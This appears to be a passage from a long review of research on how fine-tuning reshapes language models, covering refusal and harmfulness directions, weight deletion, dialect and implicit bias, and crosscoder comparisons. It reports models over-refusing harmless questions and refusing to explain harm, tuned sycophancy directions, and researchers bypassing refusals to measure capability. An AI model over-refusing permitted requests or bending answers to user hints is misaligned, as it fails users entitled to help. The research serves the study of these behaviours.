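Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and tuned models on four properties, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families. To locate factual knowledge, they used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". As a model processed the false statement, they replaced its internal state for one token at one layer with the state from the true statement. If the model's output moved from "false" towards "true", the inserted state carried relevant information.

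Repeating this for every token and layer produced a map of where each model stored the facts. The maps for the base Llama model and Meta's tuned version were nearly identical, with correlations between 0.98 and 1 on seven sets of statements. The researchers also copied states from one model into the other. Copies from the base model almost always worked in the tuned one, but copies in the other direction often failed. So the tuned model could still use the old representations of facts, but had also developed new ones that the base model could not use.

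Tuning hardly changed the model's internal direction for truth. When applied to the tuned model, a probe built from the base model classified statements as true or false about as well as the tuned model's own probe, with gaps of less than four percentage points on six test sets. The base model's direction also steered the tuned model's verdicts as well as the tuned model's own direction did.

The refusal direction, by contrast, transferred poorly from the base model to the tuned one. When Du and colleagues added the tuned model's refusal direction to its internal states, it refused all the harmless requests in their test. With the base model's direction, it refused only 8 per cent of them. But the base model's direction produced refusals 85 per cent of the time in another version of Llama, which was tuned only with supervised training. How far the refusal direction changes may therefore depend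 on the kind of tuning, although the two versions also came from different developers and were trained on different data.

Du and colleagues could not explain how tuning changes the fourth property, confidence. Tuned models tend to be more confident in their answers than base models, but the neurons known to regulate confidence looked much the same before and after tuning.

These results favour the view that knowledge survives tuning, but the study tested the locations of cities, the symbols of chemical elements and the meanings of Spanish words, which models are not tuned to withhold. It shows that teaching a model to refuse leaves unrelated facts where they were, and is weaker evidence about facts the model has learned to refuse to discuss.

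A model may also gain a new refusal direction without changing how it understands harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that models represent harmfulness and refusal in different directions. A model could then represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway, or refuse a request that it represents as harmless, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

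Maruyama and Pace's steering experiments fit this finding. The finished Olmo chat model refused about 32 per cent of a mix of harmful and harmless questions. Pushing its internal state towards harmfulness could make it refuse nearly everything, but pushing it away from harmfulness lowered the rate only modestly. If the model refused only because it detected harm, the second push should have worked about as well, so something else must also lead it to refuse.

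### When a direction for harm appears

If harmfulness has a direction of its own, tuning might create that direction or only put it to use. Maruyama and Pace examined this question in 39 saved copies of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of pretraining to the finished chat model. Simple probe scores were high from the start, so they couldn't settle the question. A fairer test paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same sentence structure. On this test, the untrained network scored between roughly 0.5 and 0.7, and later copies scored higher.

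In a more direct test, the researchers steered the finished chat model by adding directions taken from six points in training, one at a time. Directions from the earliest copies either produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect. Those from about step 100,000 onwards, in a first stage of at least 900,000 steps, modestly changed the refusal rate in the expected way. Olmo therefore seems to have had a usable direction for harmfulness long before anyone tuned it.

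Tuning changed that direction. The directions from the tuned copies closely resembled one another, differed from the base model's, and steered the chat model much more strongly than the base model's did. The seven kinds of harm never merged into one direction, but hate speech and privacy violations, which had been among the furthest from the general harm direction, moved closer to it when supervised training began. This is weak evidence that tuning can change how a model represents insults. Maruyama and Pace interpret such changes cautiously because most of the shifts they saw affected every category alike and may reflect a general rearrangement of the model's internal space.

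That rearrangement also complicates the steering result. An early direction may have failed in the finished model because later training had moved things around, even if it could have worked in the earlier model. Recent web text can also include chatbots' answers, so some base models may have learned about refusal from tuned ones.

### Deleting a few weights in a million

A direction shows what a model represents, but not which weights it needs in order to act. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that models depend on to write harmful replies. They worked mainly with tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. For a harmful request and a harmful reply, they gave each weight W a score:

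score(W) = W · ∂L/∂W, where L = −log p(reply | request)

L is low when the model gives the reply a high probability. The derivative ∂L/∂W measures how L changes when the weight increases slightly. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −W, so L changes by about −W · ∂L/∂W. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.2, the score, W · ∂L/∂W, is −0.1. Deleting the weight then raises L by about 0.1 and makes the harmful reply less likely, so the weight was helping to produce it.

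Orgad and colleagues averaged the scores over 412 harmful requests and picked out the weights that helped most. They set these to zero, except for any that also mattered for ordinary requests. This removed only five to ten weights in every million. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had practically no effect.

The researchers scored harm from 0 to 1, based on both a model's willingness to comply and the usable detail in its reply. Because tuned models refuse most harmful requests, the researchers used known ways of getting past refusals to see what the models could still produce. Llama's score fell from 0.55 to 0.04 in a test where it could still refuse, and from 0.67 to 0.35 in one that disabled refusal as well. Part of the improvement therefore came from extra refusals, and the rest from a real loss of ability. The altered models often wrote repetitive nonsense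 instead of a usable answer.

When Orgad and colleagues chose weights using only requests for malicious software, deleting those weights also reduced hate speech, sexual content and instructions for physical violence. Weights shared across such different harms probably help the model comply with a type of request it has learned to treat as forbidden, rather than store the meaning of a particular slur or the design of a particular bomb.

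The models mostly kept their general abilities but became worse at following instructions. They also became more cautious with harmless questions close to forbidden ones. Llama's refusal rate on ordinary personal finance questions rose from 2.3 to 70.1 per cent. The smaller Qwen model still answered nearly all of them, but 73 per cent of its responses began with an apology.

For comparison, the researchers tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, using a thousand trivia questions, but the models lost the ability to write harmful replies about as fast as they lost the facts. The ability to write harmful replies is therefore unusually easy to separate from the rest of a model. The next question is whether tuning made it easy to separate.

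### Tuning packs the weights together

Orgad and colleagues measured how much harmful output they could remove from base and tuned models for a given loss of accuracy on trivia questions. When they let accuracy fall by up to five percentage points, they removed 47.5 per cent of the harmful output from the base Llama model and 92.2 per cent from the tuned one. They call this compression, meaning that after tuning, harmful replies depend on a smaller set of weights that is more distinct from the weights for everything else.

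Saved copies of Olmo 3 7B show when this happens. The table gives the reduction in harm achieved with a loss of at most ten points of trivia accuracy.

| Last stage of training completed | Refusal still possible | Refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 47.1% | not tested |
| Intermediate training | 54.7% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | not tested |
| Supervised examples | 82.4% | 38.5% |
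| DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

The right-hand column is more informative because the model cannot improve its score there by refusing. After supervised training, deleting weights mostly strengthened refusal and had much less effect on the ability to produce harmful content. After DPO, which trains the model on comparisons between answers, the same procedure removed nearly all the harmful output. Orgad and colleagues suggest that tuning first adds a mechanism that blocks harmful replies and later reorganises the mechanisms that produce them. If so, the deeper change came during DPO.

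The comparison has weaknesses. The DPO copy also had more training than the supervised one, and Orgad and colleagues concede that only a controlled experiment could show what caused the change. A ten-point allowance is also generous for a model that answered only about 40 per cent of the trivia questions correctly to begin with. The base Qwen models were almost as compressed as their tuned versions. They already refused at least 40 per cent of the harmful requests, and the researchers suspect that the models' pretraining text contained examples of refusal.

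Despite this compression, the weights for producing harmful text were spread over more than a quarter of the layers in Llama and more than half in the Qwen models, whereas refusal depended on a few neighbouring layers. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, seem to disagree. In six models with one to seven billion weights, they replaced the state of one layer during a harmful request with its state during a nearly identical harmless one. Late layers had the largest effect, so they proposed that early layers register harm and late layers produce it. But they measured only the probabilities of the next token, which in a tuned model is often the start of a refusal. They may have found the layers that determine how a reply begins, while Orgad and colleagues tested the writing of a whole reply.

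### Production and recognition

Orgad and colleagues then tested whether models that had lost the ability to write harmful replies could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it.

| Test | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in replies (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
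| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

Production nearly disappeared, while recognition and explanation remained but were somewhat impaired. The most serious impairment is the false alarms. The model calls about a third of harmless requests harmful, so it has become worse at sorting cases under a concept, which is one of the five abilities.

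The models' ordinary replies would not have shown any of this. When asked why a request was harmful, the altered models refused to answer almost every time, and the researchers had to prevent refusals before they could grade any explanations. The models mostly still understood the subject, but a user would have concluded from the refusals that they no longer did.

The researchers could also impair a model's ability to produce harmful text without impairing its ability to refuse, and vice versa. But refusal was more closely connected to explaining why a request is harmful. When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal, explanations got worse in both models, and in one version of the experiment they became absurd. Qwen explained that a request to pirate software was harmful because "pirate software" was ambiguous and might mean games about pirates. That version removed far more weights than the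 others, so it may have damaged the explanations by accident. Explanation quality also fell in the gentler version, from 4.6 to 3.0 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.7 in Qwen, partly because the models answered the harmful requests instead of analysing them.

Both sides of the debate can use these results. Those who think tuning only selects what a model says can point out that recognition and explanation survived when the models lost the ability to produce harmful replies. Further training restored much of that ability, so much of the underlying knowledge must have remained. But the recovery was incomplete, and some of the new replies had the form of instructions but no usable content, which supports the view that tuning also changes what a model understands.

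People who think tuning changes more than what a model says can cite the compression. The ability to produce harmful text became much easier to remove from a tuned model than from its base version, and a change in the odds of certain sentences would not by itself explain that. Tuning reorganised something in the model that underlies the refusals.

On the evidence so far, tuning mainly reorganised a skill. Orgad and colleagues compare their results with the philosophical distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing facts about it. A person who could not build a bomb may still be able to define the word, tell fireworks from land mines, and understand why people should leave a station where police have found a live device. Writing directions for a bomb is not one of the five abilities, so a chatbot that had lost only that skill would likewise have kept its conceptual competence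 with "bomb".

### Leaving the material out of training

Developers can keep a model from learning something by leaving it out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the training text. The resulting models knew much less about the subject but did just as well on unrelated tests. Further training on the missing material restored the knowledge only slowly, much as Jain and colleagues' control model took ten times as long to learn to write plot twists. But the filtered models could still reason with the missing facts when a prompt supplied them.

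Filtering slurs out of the training data would be a poor way to stop a model from using them. A model trained without the word "Boche" would not write it, but it would also fail to recognise the insult when a user wrote it, and it could not help a student who had found the word in an old newspaper. Raters want a model that recognises the insult but does not use it. Tuning can in principle produce such a model, because it can change what the model writes without removing its knowledge.

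### How far the tools reach

Probes detect only the properties that researchers have thought to label, and these studies used broad labels such as "toxic" and "harmful". None of them checked whether a base model and its tuned version drew the same conclusions from a slur, or whether both could tell a quotation from an insult. The models were also small by 2026 standards, with at most 32 billion weights. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful production became more separable as models grew, so these results may not carry over to the chatbots most people use.

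Deleting weights can show that a model needs certain weights to write harmful replies, but not that those weights are enough on their own. Orgad and colleagues point out that a model left with only those weights stops working altogether, because a harmful reply also depends on the general machinery for producing language.

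## Does tuning change the associations behind the words?

A chatbot that never uses the slur "Boche" might still associate Germans with cruelty when it judges particular people. A model can keep its knowledge of bombs while refusing to discuss them, and it might keep a prejudice in the same way. Researchers have tested this mostly with stereotypes about race and gender, comparing what a model says about a group with how it behaves when nobody asks about the group directly.

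A model can have an association without misunderstanding anything, just as a historian can know what people implied about Germans by calling them "Boche" without believing it. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2025) separates what a word means from what tends to go with it, using three statements about nurses in America today: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first follows from what "nurse" means, while the other two only happen to be true. The third can lead to an offensive guess, such as that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit.

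Resnik argues that language models have no basis for telling these statements apart, because in text all three are just words that tend to occur together, and that there are limits to how much RLHF can help. This seems too pessimistic. Text also contains complaints about people who assume every woman in a hospital is a nurse, so a model could learn from it which guesses cause offence. Experiments are needed to show whether models learn this and whether tuning helps.

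### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested for prejudice without ever mentioning race. They gave models a tweet in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or a version in standard American English. The models then had to complete a sentence about what a person who says this tends to be. For each trait, the researchers compared the probabilities:

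association = average of log( p(trait | African American English) / p(trait | standard English) )

If "lazy" had a probability of 0.02 after the first version and 0.01 after the second, the logarithm of their ratio would be about 0.69. Equal probabilities give zero. The researchers called associations covert if dialect alone triggered them, and overt if they appeared when the researchers asked about African Americans by name.

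The study tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4's strongest overt associations included "intelligent" and "ambitious", while its strongest covert ones included "suspicious" and "aggressive". The covert stereotypes were closer to those Americans expressed in a 1933 survey than to those in any later survey. In imaginary trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7 per cent of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1 per cent.

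To see what human feedback had contributed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5.

| Associations with African Americans or their dialect | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt: favourability of top traits (−2 to 2) | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert: favourability of top traits (−2 to 2) | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Overt: strength of stereotypes | 0.14 | −0.12 |
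| Covert: strength of stereotypes | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Both overt changes were statistically significant, but neither covert change was. We would expect this result if tuning changed only what a model says. But the comparison uses few measurements, so it could have missed a moderate change in the covert stereotypes, and the two models may differ in more than human feedback. The comparison is good evidence that a strong prejudice survived tuning, but weaker evidence that tuning didn't change it at all.

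The prejudice also appears in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They measured the gap between dialects with Cohen's d, the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

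Given one tweet at a time, the models rated standard English higher on good traits and lower on bad ones. The gap was about 0.59 to 0.69 for being articulate and below 0.2 for determination. Most gaps grew when the models were given both versions together, and DeepSeek's grew by 52 per cent on average. In these side-by-side tests, DeepSeek and the GPT model had even larger gaps when the prompt named the dialects, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that naming the group made models more favourable. One possible reason for the difference is that Kondapally and colleagues named a way of writing rather than a group of people, and raters may have penalised only insults to people.

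All three models had already been tuned, and the study included no base models, so it cannot show whether tuning had weakened the prejudice. The researchers also tuned Llama themselves, training it to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This narrowed the gap on about half of the traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but in side-by-side comparisons the gap widened on eight of the 12 traits. The model had learned to give more equal ratings in the situation it trained on, but much of the association remained.

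Ratings may even pass the prejudice on. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier research which found that reward models often give higher scores to standard English than to African American English. If a reward model penalises a dialect, tuning on its scores is unlikely to reduce a language model's prejudice against the people who speak that dialect.

### Pairing words with groups

Psychologists measure people's automatic associations by timing how quickly they sort words. Someone who associates men with careers tends to sort faster when they press the same key for male names and career words. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; not the Bai who led Anthropic's study of helpfulness and harmlessness) adapts this into a written test. The model is given two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, such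 as "wedding" and "office", and must write one of the names next to each word.

bias = (share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype) − 1

A fully stereotyped answer scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and an even split scores 0.

The team tested eight tuned models on 21 stereotypes and found bias in 19. GPT-4 had done well on standard tests of prejudice. When a question gave too little information to choose between two people, it correctly declined to choose 98 per cent of the time. But in one word test it gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". It also tended to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a white one for an executive job. *PNAS* published a later version of this work in 2025. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) similarly reports that models showed no bias when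 asked directly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender".

Bai, Wang and colleagues did not test any base models, so their results show that these associations exist after tuning but not where they came from. Other work suggests that a model can override them. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested newer models from four companies on 15 of the stereotypes, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

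| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Both columns for Claude describe the same model, so reasoning must have changed how it used its associations, not whether it had them. Apsel and Jones also tried words such as "cause", which is neutral but often appears near words like "damage". Reasoning did not reduce these associations in the same way. The Claude and OpenAI models therefore seem to have recognised social stereotypes and corrected for them, which is some evidence that they could tell an acceptable inference from an unacceptable one. They corrected least when the words described skin tone, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people.

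Models' refusals suggest that they have learned only part of this distinction. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to fill blanks with the name of a group. When the sentence was about caste, the models refused 8.7 per cent of prompts with a negative description, such as "polluted", but only 1.0 per cent of those with a positive one, such as "pure". When they answered, they almost always chose the stereotyped group. Yet calling only the upper castes pure implies that the other castes are impure.

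The study's results fit poorly with its larger claim that models counter stereotypes on obvious tests and reproduce them on subtle ones. In the most obvious test, which asked models to choose people for positions of authority, 98 per cent of the answers followed the stereotype, compared with 82 per cent in a subtler sentence-completion test.

### Reading "black" as a colour

Unlike these word tests, *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and tuned versions of a model, Meta's Llama 3 70B. It found that tuning had made one kind of bias worse. Some of its 9,232 prompts asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". Others asked how strongly it agreed that "black" was related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet".

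Tuning reduced agreement with the stereotype from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. But in the pairing test, the share of answers that linked "black" with weapons, guilt or unpleasant words rose from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent. Random pairing would give 50 per cent. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names that suggest a person's race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the tuned model's share fell to 38.5 per cent. When they stated that the words were colours, the share was 93.6 per cent, almost the same as in the original test.

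This suggested that the tuned model took "black" for a colour and so did not treat the task as one about people. To check, the researchers looked inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They saved the model's internal state for "black" or "white" in a pairing prompt and inserted it into a question that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They then measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed:

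race-blind score = (change in probability of "color") − (change in probability of "race")

| What the pairing prompt contained | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" alone | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names that suggest race | −0.038 | −0.345 |

A positive score means that the state pointed towards colour. In the base model, the state for the ambiguous words pointed about equally towards both meanings. After tuning, it was almost indistinguishable from the state for explicit colour words.

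A change in the odds of certain replies would not produce this result. The researchers recorded the model's internal state while it was reading the prompt, before it began to answer, and that state represented a different sense of the same word. The interpretation also affected the answers. When the researchers inserted states from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the tuned 8B model, its biased pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. Changes to the early layers, where a model resolves what words refer to, helped most. Training those layers on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms lowered the figure to 42.3 per cent. It also cut agreement with openly stated stereotypes from 61.1 to 11.5 per cent, so making race more prominent did not make the model more openly prejudiced.

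A good reader of a list containing "black", "white", "guilty" and "rifle" would notice that the first two words might refer to people, and that one way of completing the list would insult them. A model that no longer considers the racial sense has become worse at applying a word to a new case and at seeing what follows from it, which are two of the five abilities that make up conceptual competence. The raters presumably wanted a model that noticed the insult and avoided it.

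One reason to doubt this conclusion is that nothing in the list refers to people, so a reader who takes "black" for a colour has not clearly made a mistake. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, which is a reasonable test of harm but a strict test of understanding. In the table, the tuned model also distinguishes names from colour words far more sharply than the base model does. Tuning may therefore have made the model better at separating the two senses while giving it the wrong default for ambiguous cases. Some of that improvement may only reflect that tuned models are better at answering multiple-choice questions.

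Better instruction-following could also explain part of the rise in biased pairings. A base model that often ignores the task will give biased pairings close to 50 per cent of the time, whatever associations it has. But this would not explain why names produced so much less bias than "black" in the same tuned model. A more serious problem is that the behaviour and the mechanism were studied in models of different sizes. The tuned 8B model agreed with 61.1 per cent of openly stated stereotypes and the 70B model with only 8.1 per cent, so the 8B model did not show the contrast that the mechanism was meant to explain.

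### Stereotypes from pretraining onwards

A much larger comparison found little change of this kind. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined more than 780 saved copies of models from different points in training. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and measured which one a model found more probable:

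preference = average of [ log P(stereotyped sentence) − log P(opposite sentence) ]

In the smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion weights, most of the bias appeared in the first 7 per cent of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language skills. Stereotypes were stronger when their words occurred together more often in the training text. Later stages, including supervised tuning and DPO, left the overall level of bias about the same.

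The researchers then looked inside three pairs of base and tuned models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. They added random noise to the word for the group, which disrupted the preference, and restored the original internal state at one point to see how much of the preference returned:

recovery = (restored − disrupted) / (original − disrupted)

A value of 1 means the restored state brought back the whole preference. States from the base model worked about as well in the tuned model as the tuned model's own, and vice versa. Tuning changed the strength of the preference only modestly. For stereotypes about professions, the preference grew by 14.1 per cent in OLMo 2 and 9.7 per cent in Qwen2.5 but shrank by 8.9 per cent in Llama 3.2. For race, it shrank slightly in all three. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about politics, reporting that tuning made Llama 3.1 8B's output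 neutral but left its partisan associations intact.

Yahia and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, since tuning might leave a stereotype in place and still change which words trigger it. "Italy" is not ambiguous the way "black" is, and a model scoring a sentence's probability does not have to determine what a user's task is about. The models in the two studies also differed greatly in size.

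Tuning sometimes builds an association that the base model barely had. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined seven ways a hint in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by the user, can sway a model's answer. Base models almost never followed the hints. The tuned models had internal directions for these biases, and steering along them changed the answers. The base models had only traces of the biases, which were three to five times weaker and pointed in almost unrelated directions. In four of the model families, the average cosine similarity between the base and tuned directions was between 0.04 and 0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Part of this difference may be a general change in how tuned models use context. But it shows that tuning can reorganise what a model does with a user's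 words, in this case in a way that led less reliably to the right answer.

### Fewer conceptions of the same thing

People who understand a word equally well may still think about it differently. They can disagree about which politicians are alike, or what colour they associate with "obligation". In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) call this variety conceptual diversity and ask whether tuning reduces it in language models.

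They compared five pairs of models with 7 billion weights. In each pair, only one model had been tuned on human or AI preferences. In four of the pairs, the other model had already been trained on supervised examples, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of preference tuning. To imitate a population, they gave each model invented identities (a person's age, home town, job and so on) or made its choice of words more random.

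Each simulated person named a colour for 199 words, twice per word. The researchers had the same data from real people, who had picked from 88 colours. For each word they compared how far one person's two answers lay apart with how far different people's answers lay apart:

diversity = average of | difference within a person − difference between people | / √2

If a typical person's two colours for "obligation" differed by 10 units and different people's colours differed by 30, the score would be 20/√2, or about 14. If both differences were 30, the score would be zero. A model that answered at random would therefore get a low score, however varied its answers. The human participants scored 15.82.

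A second test used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model estimated how many distinct conceptions of each thing the answers reflected. For human answers, the probability of more than one conception was 0.43 for common animals and 0.69 for American politicians.

No model came close to human diversity on these measures, and the preference-tuned models were generally less diverse than their counterparts without that tuning. The lower diversity fits the formula for RLHF, which concentrates probability on high-scoring answers. A model could therefore lose variety in its answers without any change in how it represents finches or politicians. A single speaker also doesn't need a whole population's conceptions to understand a word. The loss matters more if a chatbot has to recognise that other people see a thing differently, such as when a group has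 reclaimed a slur that outsiders still hear as an insult. Murthy, Ullman and Hu did not test whether tuning affects that ability.

### Understanding what someone implies

If you ask a man whether he is coming to a party and he says that he has to work, he means no. Linguists call the ability to work this out pragmatic competence, and the evidence suggests that tuning improves it. In 2023 Laura Ruis and colleagues found that models tuned on example instructions interpreted such replies much better than base models, which did little better than guessing. In 2025 Kefan Yu and colleagues compared models after pretraining, supervised tuning and preference tuning. Their base models already showed some sensitivity to implied meaning, and both kinds of tuning improved it. Part of the gain may come from learning to answer test questions, but practice in responding to people's requests probably also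 teaches a model something about what people mean.

Speakers also have to decide how much to imply. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied this with a situation in which someone has baked a bad cake and asks for an opinion. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to choose something like "not amazing". An established model of human politeness treats the choice as a weighted sum:

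value of a remark = w₁ · informativeness + w₂ · kindness + w₃ · impression made

Informativeness depends on how well a listener could work out the speaker's true opinion from the remark. Kindness depends on how good an opinion the listener would infer. The last term depends on how well the remark shows the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The speaker is more likely to choose a remark with a higher value. The researchers estimated the weights from language models' choices.

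They tuned two instruction-following models with every combination of two sets of ratings and two training methods, which produced eight tuned models. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. Training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data led to more weight on kindness than training on a dataset that stressed truthfulness and following instructions. But the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of ratings.

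These weights describe what a speaker cares about, not what she understands. A model that switches from "terrible" to "not amazing" may have understood both phrases equally well before tuning. The estimates also assume that the politeness model fits, and even a good fit would not prove that a network makes the calculation it describes. The study therefore shows that tuning changes priorities in conversation, but evidence of better comprehension has to come from tests like those of Ruis and Yu.

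### Comparing two models feature by feature

All these studies, like probes, looked for something chosen in advance. A crosscoder instead searches for whatever differs between two models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) used one to compare the base and chat versions of Google's small Gemma 2 2B.

A crosscoder is a separate network that reads the internal states of both models as they process the same text. It learns a dictionary of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept, and rebuilds both states from the few features that are active:

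base state ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + … + constant
chat state ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + constant

The number f₁ is the strength of the first feature in the text and is the same in both lines. The vectors b₁ and c₁ describe how each model represents that feature. If b₁ has a length of zero and c₁ does not, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. A simple score expresses this:

½ · (1 + (length of c − length of b) / (the greater of the two lengths))

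It is 1 for a feature found only in the chat model, 0.5 for one equally strong in both, and 0 for one found only in the base model.

Earlier work used this score to classify concepts as new, but Minder and colleagues showed that many of them were not. The usual training method penalises long vectors, so it can shrink b₁ to zero when the base model merely represents a concept more weakly. The crosscoder may also rebuild the concept in the base model from a combination of other features. To detect these errors, the researchers measured how much of a supposedly new feature was present in the base model's state, relative to the chat model's. A ratio near zero means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means that both models have it.

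The usual method labelled 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, but most failed this check. The researchers then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features and does not penalise length. It found fewer new features, but far more of them were genuine. Adding these features to the base model's state brought its predictions closer to the chat model's, so they accounted for some of the change in behaviour.

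The genuine features included ones for false information, personal questions to the chatbot, the markers that separate turns in a conversation, and several kinds of trigger for refusal. These mostly concern an assistant's job. The feature for false information is compatible with Du and colleagues' finding that tuning barely changes a model's direction for truth, because a base model could distinguish true statements from false ones without having a feature for falsehoods that need correcting. The several refusal features suggest that the chat model had learned to distinguish between grounds for refusing, which it would not need to do just to avoid bad words.

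This evidence comes from one layer of one small model. Minder and colleagues note that researchers have often supposed tuning mainly repurposes existing abilities, but that conclusive evidence is still lacking. A concept can also change without becoming a new feature. If tuning moved the representation of "Boche" closer to other insults, a crosscoder might still list it as shared by both models.

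### Which abilities moved

The table brings together the comparisons that bear most directly on what tuning changes.

| Ability or tendency | Change with tuning | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking favourably of a group when asked | Large improvement | −0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2 (Hofmann and colleagues) |
| Judging people without regard to dialect | No clear change | −1.15 to −1.03 on the same scale (Hofmann and colleagues) |
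| Pairing "black" with bad things | More stereotyped | 64.1% to 91.4% (Sun and colleagues) |
| Noticing that "black" may mean race | Worse in ambiguous prompts | Race-blind score from −0.02 to 0.19 (Sun and colleagues) |
| Preferring stereotyped sentences about professions | Small changes in both directions | −8.9% to +14.1% (Yahia and colleagues) |
| Reflecting the variety of people's concepts | Generally worse | Varies by model (Murthy, Ullman and Hu) |
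| Working out what a speaker implies | Better | Varies by model and test |

The largest change in the table is in what models say about a group when asked, which is also what raters can most easily see. The stereotypes themselves changed little in most comparisons. Besides hiding them, tuning made Llama more likely to read an ambiguous word in one of its senses and gave Gemma new features for situations an assistant encounters. Tuned models understand implied meanings better, but at least one model family became worse at noticing when a word might refer to people.

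These studies tested inferences and new cases far more than the other abilities. None tested a base model and its tuned version on defining a slur or telling an insult from a quoted insult.

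## Does tuned behaviour spread by meaning or by wording?

The best evidence of what tuning has taught a model comes from cases that raters never judged. If the model has learned a concept, such as what an insult is, its new behaviour should carry over to other wordings and languages with the same meaning, but not to harmless cases that share only the words. If it has only learned to avoid certain words, it should avoid them even in harmless cases and still produce insults that are worded differently or in another language.

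Suppose raters have penalised a model for using insults in English, including "Boche", and for helping with violence. The two hypotheses, that tuned behaviour spreads by meaning and that it spreads by wording, predict different behaviour in new cases.

| New case | If the model learned the wording | If the model learned the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks how to kill a process | Refuses, because "kill" appeared in penalised exchanges | Explains how to stop the program |
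| A student asks what "Boche" meant on a 1916 poster | Refuses, or avoids the word | Quotes the word and explains the insult |
| A user writing in Korean asks for the same insult in translation | Writes it as readily as before tuning | Declines to write it |

Each test has a weakness. A model that reads Korean badly may fail to recognise the insult and so write it, whatever it learned from tuning. If slurs are taboo words, as Lepore and Anderson once proposed, a refusal to quote "Boche" would be correct. Passing every test would show that tuning had used a concept, but the model might already have learned that concept in pretraining.

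### Harmless requests with alarming words

*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) examines how much a single word matters in eight chat models with up to 27 billion weights. It uses two older collections of harmless requests for measuring over-refusal: XSTest, which was written by hand, and OR-Bench, which has about 80,000 requests.

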